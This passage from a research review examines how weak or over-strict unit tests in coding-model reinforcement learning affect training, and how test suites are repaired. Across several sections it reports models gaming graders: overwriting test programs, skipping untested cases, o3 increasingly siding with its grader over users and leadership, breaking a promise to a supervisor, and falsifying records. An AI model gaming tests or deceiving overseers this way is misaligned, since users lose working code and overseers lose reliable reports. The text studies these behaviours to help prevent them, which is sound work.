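The share of wrong code was also fairly small. About 15% of the programs rewarded under the original tests failed the extra tests, but only about 48% of those were actually wrong, so wrong code made up roughly 7% of the rewarded programs.

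Zhang could use programs sampled before training to predict which tasks would produce false rewards. Across tasks, the share of passing samples that failed the extra tests had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among the programs rewarded later, and controlling for task difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 training tasks that the check had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

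If training amplified these errors, their share should have grown. It averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two other small models, from DeepSeek and Meta, showed no growth either, and the share for the DeepSeek model fell slightly. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and again found no growth. The result is reliable for the DeepSeek model, but the runs with Meta's model varied so much that a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

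The lack of growth is surprising because some updates rewarded only false positives. In 11.9% of the sets of eight attempts with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests.

Zhang argues that training selected errors the models were already making. For 11 wrong outputs that repeatedly earned rewards, Zhang had the untrained models write new programs and kept those that passed the original tests. Nine of the 11 wrong outputs were at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' passing programs, though another way of averaging gives seven. The trained model also did not settle on one wrong program that passed. On the task with the most false positives, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different.

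Weak tests may have harmed training on some tasks, but the evidence is weak. On 47 new tasks whose original tests were weak, the Qwen model trained with the extra tests did 1.60 points better, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81 new MBPP tasks. Zhang looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, and five tasks account for most of it. The DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern.

The three models, from different companies, tended to produce false positives on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 between their per-task rates. A gap in the tests that rewards one model's mistake is therefore likely to reward another's.

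### One wrong answer, accepted on one task or on 64

Zhang compared weak tests with stronger ones but did not control whether the weak tests accepted the same errors. Li and colleagues controlled this in a setting simple enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

Li and colleagues used 64 tasks, the multiplications from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, with only about 100,000 parameters. It always answers with a two-digit string from 00 to 99. On each task, the reward program accepts the correct product and one wrong string. For 6 × 7, for example, it might accept both 42 and 97. They first trained base models on examples that included some of these wrong answers. These models had an average accuracy of 44% and a hack fraction of 0.128.

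The experiment then varied leak universality, the fraction of tasks that accept the same wrong answer. At the low end, 1/64, each task accepted a different wrong string. At the high end, 1, all 64 tasks accepted the same one. In both cases, every task accepted exactly one of the 99 possible wrong answers, so an audit that counted errors would have found no difference.

The base model's hack fraction was 0.128. After training, it rose to 0.160 when all the tasks shared one wrong answer and fell to 0.025 when each task had its own. True accuracy after training was 84.0% with a shared wrong answer and 97.4% with separate ones.

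The rise from 0.128 to 0.160 is weak evidence of amplification, because the ten runs averaged to get 0.160 ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the base model's level. The evidence for a difference between the two ends is much stronger. The table shows how far the hack fraction changed from its starting value with different training algorithms and step sizes. Adam is a common method for updating a model and is used here with exact probabilities. GRPO, the algorithm Zhang used, compares sampled attempts at the same task.

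| Training method and step size | Each task has its own wrong answer | All 64 tasks share one |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 (the main result) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, 0.0003 | −0.102 | −0.032 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |

The shared wrong answer always did better than the separate ones, but whether it became more or less common than in the base model depended on the step size. With larger steps it became much more common, and with Adam at a step size of 0.003 this happened in all ten runs. The problem could not be seen in the reward, because at that setting the reward program accepted nearly every answer.

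Li and colleagues also varied how many wrong answers each task accepted, from one to eight, and compared the effect with that of an eightfold change in universality. Universality explained 43% of the variation in how the odds of a wrong answer changed, and the number of accepted answers explained 12%.

A penalty for diverging from the base model moved the results towards inheritance, as the theory predicts. This did not always help. When each task had its own wrong answer, a strong penalty prevented training from suppressing those answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

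### How tasks push an answer up or down

A model uses the same parameters for every task, so an update made for one multiplication also changes its answers to others. Let V again be the pass rate, assumed equal on all tasks. Answering 97 earns a positive credit of 1 − V on a task that accepts it and a negative credit of 0 − V on a task that rejects it. Tasks that accept 97 therefore make it more likely on every task, and tasks that reject it make it less likely.

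The strength of each push depends on how often the model gives the answer on that task and on how closely the parameters link the two tasks. For the effect of task x′ on task x, Li and colleagues multiply the two:

w(x′) = K(x, x′) × π(97 | x′)

Here π(97 | x′) is the probability of answering 97 on task x′. K(x, x′) measures how much a change that makes 97 more likely on x′ also makes it more likely on x. Adding up the pushes gives

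(1 − V) × (sum of w over accepting tasks) − V × (sum of w over rejecting tasks)

This equals the total weight of all tasks multiplied by (u_eff − V), where

u_eff = (sum of w over accepting tasks) / (sum of w over all tasks)

A wrong answer's effective share, u_eff, is the fraction of the total weight on tasks where that answer passes. Training on all the tasks together makes the answer more likely if its effective share is greater than the pass rate, and less likely if the share is smaller.

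If 48 of the 64 tasks accept the answer 97 and all the weights are equal, the effective share is 75%. At a pass rate of 50%, training makes the answer more common. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, training makes it less common, because each acceptance gets a credit of only 0.1 and each rejection gets −0.9. An error can therefore become more common early in training and less common later. An answer that every task accepts has an effective share of 100%, so no task makes it less common.

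The effective share can differ greatly from the fraction of tasks that accept the answer. Suppose 16 of the 64 tasks accept 97, but the model gives that answer ten times as often on those tasks as on the others. With equal links between tasks, the effective share is 160/208, or 77%, instead of 25%. Li and colleagues tested this idea with base models that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every task. Training suppressed the answer at every universality level they tried below 1, because the tasks that rejected it had enough weight to push it down.

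To confirm that shared parameters were responsible, Li and colleagues gave each task its own copy of the same base model. The effect of universality almost disappeared. Even with a wrong answer that all 64 tasks accepted, the copies reached 95.9% accuracy and their hack fraction fell by 0.09.

The formula covers only how one wrong answer carries over from task to task. It leaves out other influences, such as how learning the correct answers affects the wrong one, and Li and colleagues found these to be about as large. In their measurements, the formula gave the right direction for the influence of other tasks in 70% of individual cases, and in 93% after averaging over tasks.

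### Two repairs that remove equally many errors

An auditor who has time for only one repair needs to know which errors to remove. Li and colleagues trained base models to give two wrong answers on each of 64 tasks, one that every task accepted and one that only that task accepted. They then repaired the reward program in two alternative ways, rejecting either the shared answer on every task or all 64 task-specific answers. Each repair removed exactly 64 accepted errors.

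At the smaller step size, accuracy was 98.7% after removing the shared answer and 90.9% after removing the separate answers, a difference of 8 points. At a step size three times as large, the difference was 38 points (uncertainty range 22 to 55). The average reward stayed above 97% in every case, so it would not have shown which repair was better.

Only the 38-point difference is good evidence about shared parameters. A comparison model that learned each task separately also did 6 points better when the shared answer was removed, because the base model already gave that answer more often. Subtracting those 6 points leaves about 32 points of the 38-point difference and about 2 points of the 8-point difference, which could be chance.

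### Could both results be right?

Li and colleagues suggest that the conflicting studies looked at errors that differ in how many tasks reward them. A wrong program that passes the tests for one MBPP task is useless on the next, so the effective share of false positives in Zhang's study may have been small. A trick such as overwriting the test file works on almost every task, and other researchers have seen models use such tricks more as training continues. On this view, ordinary gaps in the tests would be fairly harmless as long as no single error exploits many of them.

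Nobody has measured the effective share in any of those studies, and Zhang's results do not fit the low end of the scale very well. Training drove scattered errors well below their starting level in the multiplication experiment, but the share of false positives in Zhang's stayed about the same. Perhaps the false positives had an intermediate effective share, or perhaps training on one programming task affects others too weakly for the tasks to counteract each other much.

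A simpler explanation is that the models learned different amounts. The multiplication model went from 44% to as much as 97% accuracy, while Zhang's models improved by two or three points on new tasks. A model that changes so little will keep most of its old errors, however universal they are.

Shared errors in code are also rarely identical strings, unlike those in the multiplication experiment, so training would have to link them through a common habit. If it does, the habit's effective share could be much larger than that of any single wrong program, and test gaps that look separate in an audit would reinforce the same habit. If models instead learn these errors separately for each task, correlated gaps would matter little more than scattered ones.

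Rewarding a model's own errors can do harm even when not every task rewards them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Zhu and Kang that replaced correct reference answers to mathematics questions with wrong answers the model itself had given. Accuracy on five benchmarks fell by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. This setup is harsher than training with weak tests, because the reward program also rejected the correct answers.

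Neither side of the disagreement has evidence from the environments that matter most here. Zhang's models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, while Li and colleagues planted the errors they studied. Gupta and Joshi searched the literature up to September 2026 and found audits of the tests that agents face, but no study of how training on faulty tests affects them. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

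A direct test would use repository tasks on which a model sometimes makes the same kind of mistake, such as failing to handle a missing value. Researchers could weaken the tests so that this mistake passes on 10%, 50% or all of the tasks, and let unrelated mistakes pass on the rest to keep the number of gaps constant. If the model made the mistake more often on new tasks as the percentage rose, training would be spreading it from one task to another. If the rate stayed flat while the model clearly improved in other ways, that would suggest that gaps that let the same mistake through are no worse than gaps that let different ones through.

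## Can shared gaps teach a model to aim at the tests?

Two models can submit the same patch for django-10973, one because it forgot about numeric passwords and the other because it ignored them, knowing that no test would try one. The patch passes and earns the same reward in both cases. The first model made an honest mistake, while the second aimed at the tests, meaning it worked out what they probably check and wrote its code to satisfy them.

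*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for a broader version of this. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has some idea of its grader, the automated process that scores its work, and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Reward hacking, a narrower term, means getting reward by a particular cheat. For example, a model could learn to skip difficult tests without having any idea of a grader.

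The argument that weak tests could produce a model that aims at tests has four steps:

1. Many coding environments have test suites with the same kinds of gap.
2. Working out what the tests check, and doing only that, earns reward in all of these environments.
3. Training on varied tasks favours strategies that work everywhere.
4. The model may therefore come to pursue passing tests as such, even when its users or developers want something else.

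Nobody has measured whether the gaps are shared, but the argument that weak suites teach a model to aim at the tests doesn't depend on it. The gaps only need to be common, because a model that guesses what each suite leaves out can benefit from an untested data type in one task and an unchecked file in another. Gaps of the same kind could even make guessing unnecessary. If no suite ever tries an empty list, a model can pass without handling one, and guessing what the tests contain gains it nothing more. Shared gaps are therefore a more direct reason to expect a model to be careless in the same way across tasks than to expect it to aim at the tests.

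### When aiming at the tests pays

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes training as a process of selection. A pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes its own selection, and how likely the pattern was beforehand also matters. A simplified training step shows how the two combine. Suppose the step multiplies the probability of each attempt by 1 + ηA, where A is the attempt's reward minus the average reward and η is a small number. If a fraction p of the attempts aim at the tests, that fraction changes by

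η × p × (1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the pass rate of the attempts that aim at the tests and R₀ is the pass rate of the rest.

This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait in a population under selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models. In its simulation, the reward depended only on the quality of an answer, but a trait still became more common if it tended to accompany good answers. Thinking about the tests might spread the same way if attempts that include it are also more careful in other respects.

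If no attempt aims at the tests, p is zero and the formula gives no growth. Growth is also slow while p is small. If aiming at the tests raises the pass rate by 20 percentage points, a step adds about 25 times as much to p when p is 50% as when it is 1%. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of pattern rich-get-richer dynamics.

For a model to learn to aim at the tests, doing so must also raise its pass rate, which weak tests do not guarantee. A shortcut can add at most five percentage points if the model already fixes the bug in 95% of its attempts, but up to 90 if it succeeds in only 10%. Models should therefore be most likely to take shortcuts on hard tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, where they planted detectable ways to cheat in text-based games. They made three puzzles harder in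 five stages, and most of the five models they tested cheated more often as the difficulty rose. The models were already trained, so the experiment does not show how training would change their behavior.

Over-strict tests may encourage aiming at the tests more than weak ones do. In a task like pylint-4551, where the tests import a function by a name the task doesn't state, a model that tries to guess what the tests import is more likely to pass than one that works only from the issue. Such tests are common in at least one training set, SWE-Gym. But the model usually cannot see the tests, so it will sometimes guess wrong and lose reward.

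### Why variety might favour a general strategy

The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore when reasoning about reward would win out over skills specific to each environment. Both can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about reward wins if it scores better from the start or improves fast enough to catch up.

When a model trains on many environments, the outcome depends on how much learning carries over between them. Suppose each environment strengthens a successful strategy by one unit, and a tenth of that carries over to every other environment. With 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gains one unit there. A strategy that works in all of them, such as reasoning about reward, gains 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9 units, in each. In this toy model, reasoning about reward can therefore start out very rare and still come to dominate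 if training includes enough different environments.

This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that it carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes several of the toy model's other assumptions as strong and unrealistic, such as the assumption that getting better at a task directly does not help the attempts that reason about reward. One reader objected that if reasoning about reward only works by drawing on ordinary skill, a model would do better to develop the skill further.

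Another reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of good programming habits. Reading the surrounding code and trying out one's own changes help on nearly every task, including those with strict tests. Varied training should strengthen these habits as well, so step 3 of the argument does not establish which general strategy will become dominant.

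Van der Weij and colleagues point out in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) that arguments about which traits spread in training are still mostly qualitative. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use it to test step 3 by measuring whether the pressure towards aiming at the tests grows as they add more kinds of coding environment.

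Mixed training can also produce a model that behaves differently in different environments. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that this depends partly on how easily the model can tell the environments apart. Tasks built by one recipe presumably look alike, which would encourage the model to approach them all the same way. But a model can probably tell a coding task with hidden tests from a conversation with a user, so whatever it learns from the tests could affect its behaviour only on tasks of that kind.

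### Siding with the grader as training proceeds

The best evidence that training can make a real model more attentive to its grader comes from Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They studied four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

Their method is to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour follows. They fine-tune two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. The measure is

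(rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them) − (rate of double quotes when users prefer them)

A positive result means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The documents have to present the two preferences as conflicting because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preference acted as if the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

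For o3, they used three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of the model for each stage of training and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, whichever other party disagreed with the grader. Its choices between the other three changed comparatively little. One of the style choices was whether code should catch errors or stop, which is close to the error handling that test suites often don't cover.

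The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller and less certain on programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, which are more like repository tasks.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of coding style. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't complete the work without that tool.

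| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader valued finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader valued honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The rates themselves are harder to interpret, because the documents seem to have made the models think more about honesty in general. At the early stage, both copies broke the promise much less often than the same model did before it was given any documents. A second task, which gave the model a reason to falsify records, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one later.

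These results support the last step of the argument, since the late model often did what it believed the grader wanted when OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They do not show that weak tests were the cause, because Højmark and colleagues did not compare o3 with a model trained on better tests. Even perfect tests might teach a model that a grader exists and is worth satisfying.

The result may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single model, so it does not overturn the original finding, but it does limit how far one can generalise from o3.

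### What models learn from exploits

Cheating can take over a training run, though often it never starts. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which the model could overwrite the program that ran its tests. Cheating took hold in two of eight cases when the model learned only by trial and reward, and in two of six when earlier fine-tuning had primed it to cheat. These numbers are too small to show whether priming made cheating more likely. At its peak, cheating accounted for 80% to 90% of attempts. In another experiment in the survey, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving only 1.2% of the problems.

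The survey also describes a case closer to ordinary weak tests, because the model could not tamper with anything. Helff and colleagues trained models on logic puzzles that called for a general rule, but the checker tested only whether the model labelled the examples correctly. The models learned to list the labels one by one, and one of them did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The same strategy exploited the same gap in every puzzle. But a model can list labels without thinking about the checker, so the result is better evidence for a shared habit than for aiming at the tests.

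Training a model to cheat can also change how it behaves in other situations. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The models chose between two ways of building a list in Python, a choice that has nothing to do with cheating. When the original version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b learned which way a grader preferred, its choices shifted towards that preference by 33 percentage points on average. The version trained to cheat shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points before this training and 15 after. The training apparently made both models more attentive to graders in general.

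Højmark and colleagues also cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in which training on overt reward hacking led to misbehaviour on prompts unlike those in training. Telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, reduced this misbehaviour but did not always prevent it.

Another experiment suggests that the spread can be limited. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated on many graded tasks, yet it did no worse than the regular model on safety tests that did not involve grading, and it still refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told the model that it would be graded and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to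 do.

If misbehaviour can stay within graded tasks, learned carelessness might be a bigger problem for ordinary users. Astral Codex Ten also discusses a theory by the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist that quick, unreflective habits carry over from graded tasks to normal use, while elaborate plans to get a high score do not. Forgetting to handle an empty list would be one such habit. So far the theory rests mainly on Nostalgebraist's experience of working with two models.

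Evidence also suggests that cheating is not one general disposition. In Roth and colleagues' games, Grok 4.1 Fast looked up a hidden answer in 56% of runs but never tampered with its opponent's instructions. GLM-5.1 looked up the answer in 10% of runs but read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. A model's use of one kind of exploit did not predict its use of another. Some of this may reflect which opportunities each model noticed.

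Other training can have the opposite effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that OpenAI mixed a small share of conversations rewarding honesty and similar traits into its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations, in areas including deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved its results on reward hacking.

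Most of these experiments used planted exploits or environments that the researchers chose for their flaws. A model that overwrites its tests has clearly done something other than the task, and the reward may teach it something about itself or its grader. If a model mistakenly omits a type conversion, it has still attempted the task and has no sign that anything went wrong. Rewarding that mistake may leave it in place, as Zhang's flat rates of false positives suggest, without teaching the model anything about tests.

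### What strict tests can and cannot discourage

A model with a fixed habit, such as always ignoring empty lists, loses reward whenever a test suite includes an empty list. Gupta and Joshi report a similar effect in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where a trigger that earned an undeserved reward only half the time did not spread.

This is less of an obstacle to a model that aims at the tests, because it can handle empty lists wherever it expects a test for them. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model will score well if it anticipates its grader correctly, so training cannot penalise the strategy itself. But the model has to know which suites are strict, and if it cannot tell, the safest way to pass is to do the whole task properly.

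Some models can apparently tell, to a degree, how easy an environment is to exploit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from hard ones, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model therefore used this representation to some extent, but the result does not show that it did so to skip work that no test would check.

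### Telling a careless model from one that aims at the tests

A wrong patch that passes the tests is weak evidence that a model was aiming at them, because a model trying to solve the task can write the same patch. The model's written reasoning is more informative but incomplete. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 models mentioned a grader in 30% to 32% of their transcripts but aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%.

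Checking whether a model's mistakes are concentrated where test coverage is weak would help show whether it has learned to aim at the tests. A model that is merely careless should fail to handle empty lists about as often in tasks that test for them as in otherwise similar tasks that do not. If it fails mainly in tasks without such a test, it has learned something about the tests. Even then, it may have learned only that certain kinds of task do not require the extra work, without any concept of a grader.

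Researchers could separate these possibilities by changing the model's beliefs. They could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to a gap that audits have found in real suites, such as missing tests for unusual inputs. One copy of the model would learn that graders test unusual inputs but users prefer shorter code that doesn't handle them. The other would learn that users need these inputs handled but graders never test them. Both copies would get the same programming tasks.

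A model that aims at the tests would handle unusual inputs more often in the first copy, while one that tries to do what users want would handle them more often in the second. A model that is careless out of habit would fail to handle them at about the same rate in both, provided the researchers had checked that it absorbed the documents and knew how to handle the inputs when asked.

Just stating the preferences in the prompt would be less reliable. When Højmark and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.5, it identified the conflict between grader and users as a test and followed the users' preferences. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a related problem with models that often reason about how they are being evaluated. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and their interpretation of a test's purpose helped to explain the difference.

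Even a clear result would not establish the model's motive. The model might value reward for its own sake or want good scores for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. Whether a model's code can be trusted where no test will run depends less on the model's motive than on whether the model does worse work when it expects no check.

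## Can tests be strengthened without creating a new shared gap?

The obvious fix for a wrong patch that passes the tests is to add a test that rejects it. Doing this by hand for thousands of tasks would be very slow, so researchers mostly use language models to write the new tests. These tests are often faulty, and if one model writes them all, errors it tends to overlook will remain untested wherever the original suite missed them too.

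### The repair cycle

Most repairs of repository-level tasks follow the same cycle. A model, or sometimes a person, looks for a wrong patch that passes the current tests and writes a test meant to reject it. Software then runs the new test on the gold patch and discards the test if the gold patch fails. A final run, which some projects skip, checks that the wrong patch now fails.

Liu and colleagues give an example from the *Arctic-SWE* project. The task comes from doccmd, a tool that runs commands on the code examples in documentation files. The issue asks for doccmd to accept a folder and search everything inside it. Users can choose which file extensions count as documentation, but one wrong patch ignored their choice and always looked for the same two, with code along these lines:

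```python
if path.suffix in (".md", ".rst"):
    files.append(path)
```

This patch passed all 49 tests in the original suite. The repair agent added four more tests. The most important one sets a custom extension, leaves out `.rst`, and checks that doccmd processes a file with the custom extension and skips an `.rst` file.

| Program | Original tests | Strengthened tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed code | Fails | Fails |
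| Gold patch | Passes | Passes |
| Patch with two fixed extensions | Passes | Fails |

These runs cover only one correct program, the gold patch, so they cannot show whether the new tests would reject a different correct fix. Some methods take further precautions. *Probe to Generate* (2026) requires the model to first decide whether a patch that differs from the gold patch is a valid alternative. The model's tests may use only the project's public functions and may not depend on details such as variable names. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) replays earlier attempts to confirm that the cheating ones now fail and the honest ones still get full credit. Models then attempt the repaired task again, and the task stays out of use unless an honest attempt passes.

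### How repairs fail

Rajan tested the cycle on eight hackable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4 writing the tests. In the run that included the gold-patch check, 105 of the new tests gave a clear result, and 65 of them (61.9%) failed on the gold patch. In another run, Rajan examined six such tests and found a plain mistake in each. One expected Django's `escape` function to decode HTML when its job is to encode it. A test like this would probably reject every patch, so a model could never earn a reward on the task.

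Repair projects often use a second model to judge whether a new test blocks the wrong patch. Across four versions of the experiment, the model classified 92 tests as doing so, and Rajan could check 61 of them by running them on both the gold patch and the wrong patch. The model was wrong about 30. The gold patch failed 14 of these tests, and both patches passed the other 16. Checking that the gold patch passes removes only the first kind of mistake. In the three runs that used this check, the model was still wrong in 16 of 42 cases.

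The results for whole tasks were worse, because a task counts as repaired only if new tests block every known wrong patch. In the run without the gold-patch check, the judge rated seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The run with the check repaired two. That second result is weak evidence about the method, because a file mix-up meant the model wrote its tests against different wrong patches from the ones used for scoring. The experiment was also small, and it used an old model. Newer models may well write fewer faulty tests. The judge's errors are avoidable in any case, since running a test on two patches usually shows whether it can tell them apart.

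A test that passes on the gold patch can also be over-fitted, meaning that it demands something only the gold patch does. GPT-5 had loosened such tests in the SWE-ABS project, but Yu and colleagues still found them in 53 of the 500 tasks (10.6%) when they inspected the results. After they corrected these tests, the new versions rejected patches on 45 of the 53 tasks. Those tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 patches that SWE-ABS rejected, so the main result depends noticeably on how good the corrections were.

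The 10.6% is a share of tasks, so it does not measure how many correct patches the over-fitted tests would have rejected. That number depends on how often a correct patch happens to meet the extra demand.

### The cost of being stricter

Any added test may reject correct patches. Suppose 1,000 patches pass a set of suites and 100 of them are wrong. New tests that reject 40% of the wrong patches and 5% of the correct ones would remove 40 wrong patches and 45 correct ones. If 500 of the patches were wrong, the same tests would remove 200 wrong patches and 25 correct ones. It therefore makes sense to strengthen only the suites that audits have shown to be weak.

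Many training suites are already too strict. Liu and colleagues judged 17.6% of suites too restrictive and 30.0% too loose. In SWE-rebench V2, restrictive suites slightly outnumbered loose ones. One of its tasks is to add a missing option to a program's help text. A patch that prints the help text with the option included gets no reward, because the test requires the function to return the text instead of printing it.

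Stricter checking does not always reject more correct answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compared two programs that check answers to arithmetic questions. The looser one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers and the stricter one accepted none, while both accepted all 40 correct answers. However, the stricter program could read fewer answer formats, so it might reject correct answers written in other ways.

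Writing tests that accept correct patches and reject wrong ones seems to be hard for language models. Rajan cites a study by Lu and colleagues in which only 9.21% of model-written suites did both.

### What has worked, and at what cost

The results were much better when Rajan later counted a repair only if running the test confirmed it. Of the 324 wrong fixes confirmed in the SWE-smith training data, 290 now have a test that the gold patch passes and the wrong fix fails. So do all nine in the Open-SWE-Traces sample. These figures count wrong patches, and a task can have several, so they are not directly comparable with the figure of one task in seven.

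A test written for one wrong patch sometimes catches others. Rajan ran the new tests for eight DeepSWE tasks on all 437 passing patches for those tasks. The tests rejected the 12 patches already confirmed as wrong and 19 more. Nobody has reviewed those 19, so some may be correct.

Yu and colleagues spent only about $2.50 per task on model fees, or $1,250 for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Inspecting all the tasks by hand probably cost more, but they do not report the hours.

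Dan and colleagues relied much more on people to turn SWE-bench Pro into V2. Of the 731 tasks, they repaired 391 and discarded 89. Twenty-three professional engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that two audits had flagged, about two hours per task. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the task from the new text. The change went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

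This procedure suits over-strict tests. One task asked for a scan of installed Mac applications. Its tests required the name `Sample`, but the instructions led models to report `Sample.app`. Once the instructions included removing the `.app` ending, models that had all failed the task could solve it.

The procedure did little to strengthen weak tests, because the engineers did not write new tests. Of the 34 tasks whose main defect was weak tests, they discarded 33, and the final review repaired the other by adding a single check. Rajan's successful attacks on 23 of 100 tasks show that weak tests remained in V2. One of those tasks calls for a security option that blocks untrusted arguments, but the patch that passed blocks only the two arguments that appear in the tests. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of V2's tasks, which is good evidence that the tests no longer reject many correct patches, but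 no evidence that they reject wrong ones.

Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench fixed problems in about 30% of version 2.0's tasks, but it fixed none of the weaknesses that had let through four wrong solutions Rajan found. Repairs aimed at weak checks have worked better on such tasks. In work by Zeng and colleagues that Rajan cites, strengthening the checks cut the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks from 69.9% to 12.1%.

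### Does training on stronger tests help?

Liu and colleagues strengthened tests on a much larger scale and then measured the effect on training. Their agent produced new versions of 4,909 of the 5,351 suites they had judged too loose. Some of the changes were tiny. One old test contained the line `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list because `assertTrue` treats the 1 as an error message rather than the expected length. The agent replaced it with a comparison against the expected list.

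They then trained the same four-billion-parameter model twice on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. After 200 training steps with the strengthened tests, the model solved 59.1% of a 483-task version of SWE-bench Verified. With the original tests, it never exceeded 55.5% in the first 350 steps.

The lead at step 200 was therefore at least 3.6 percentage points. In the project's other experiments, chance variation between runs could produce differences of up to about two points. The lead is therefore probably real, although this comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind. SWE-bench Verified also has weak tests, but these should, if anything, favour the model trained on weak tests.

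It is less clear why the strengthened tests helped. The training software stopped using a task once the model had solved it in all eight attempts. By step 250, it had dropped 40.9% of the tasks under the original tests and 29.0% under the strengthened ones. So part of the gain may have come from having more tasks left to practise on, rather than from no longer rewarding wrong patches.

Zhang's experiment on MBPP found almost no benefit from stronger tests, but this need not conflict with Liu and colleagues' result. Zhang's models barely improved, and fewer than a third of the training tasks had produced false positives in an earlier check. Liu and colleagues' model started at about 47% and trained only on tasks whose test suites the audit had judged too loose.

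### One model writing all the new tests

If the old tests stay unchanged, adding new ones cannot make a suite accept a patch that it used to reject, so in this sense the repair cannot open a new gap. Liu and colleagues did not have this guarantee because they let their agent edit existing tests. Their final check required only that the gold patch pass and the unfixed code fail, so it would not have detected an edit that dropped a requirement.

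Repair is likely to leave gaps that are more alike than the original ones. Suppose 40% of suites miss empty inputs and another 40% miss failures in a called program. If the model repairing them always adds tests for empty inputs but never for failed calls, an audit will find half as many gaps as before, all of one kind. That kind will be no more common than before, but Li, Pandey and Chen's multiplication experiment suggests that removing errors shared by many tasks matters more than removing the same number of scattered errors.

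Stronger tests could even cause an error they still accept to spread. In their theory, an error spreads when its effective share is greater than the pass rate. With equal weights, an error that 40% of tasks accept would decline at a pass rate of 50%, but would start to spread if the new tests rejected other mistakes and lowered the pass rate to 35%. Nobody has tested this prediction on real coding tasks.

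Environments built from scratch are at greater risk of a shared gap. If one model writes every test, there are no developer-written tests to catch what it overlooks, and every suite may miss the same error.

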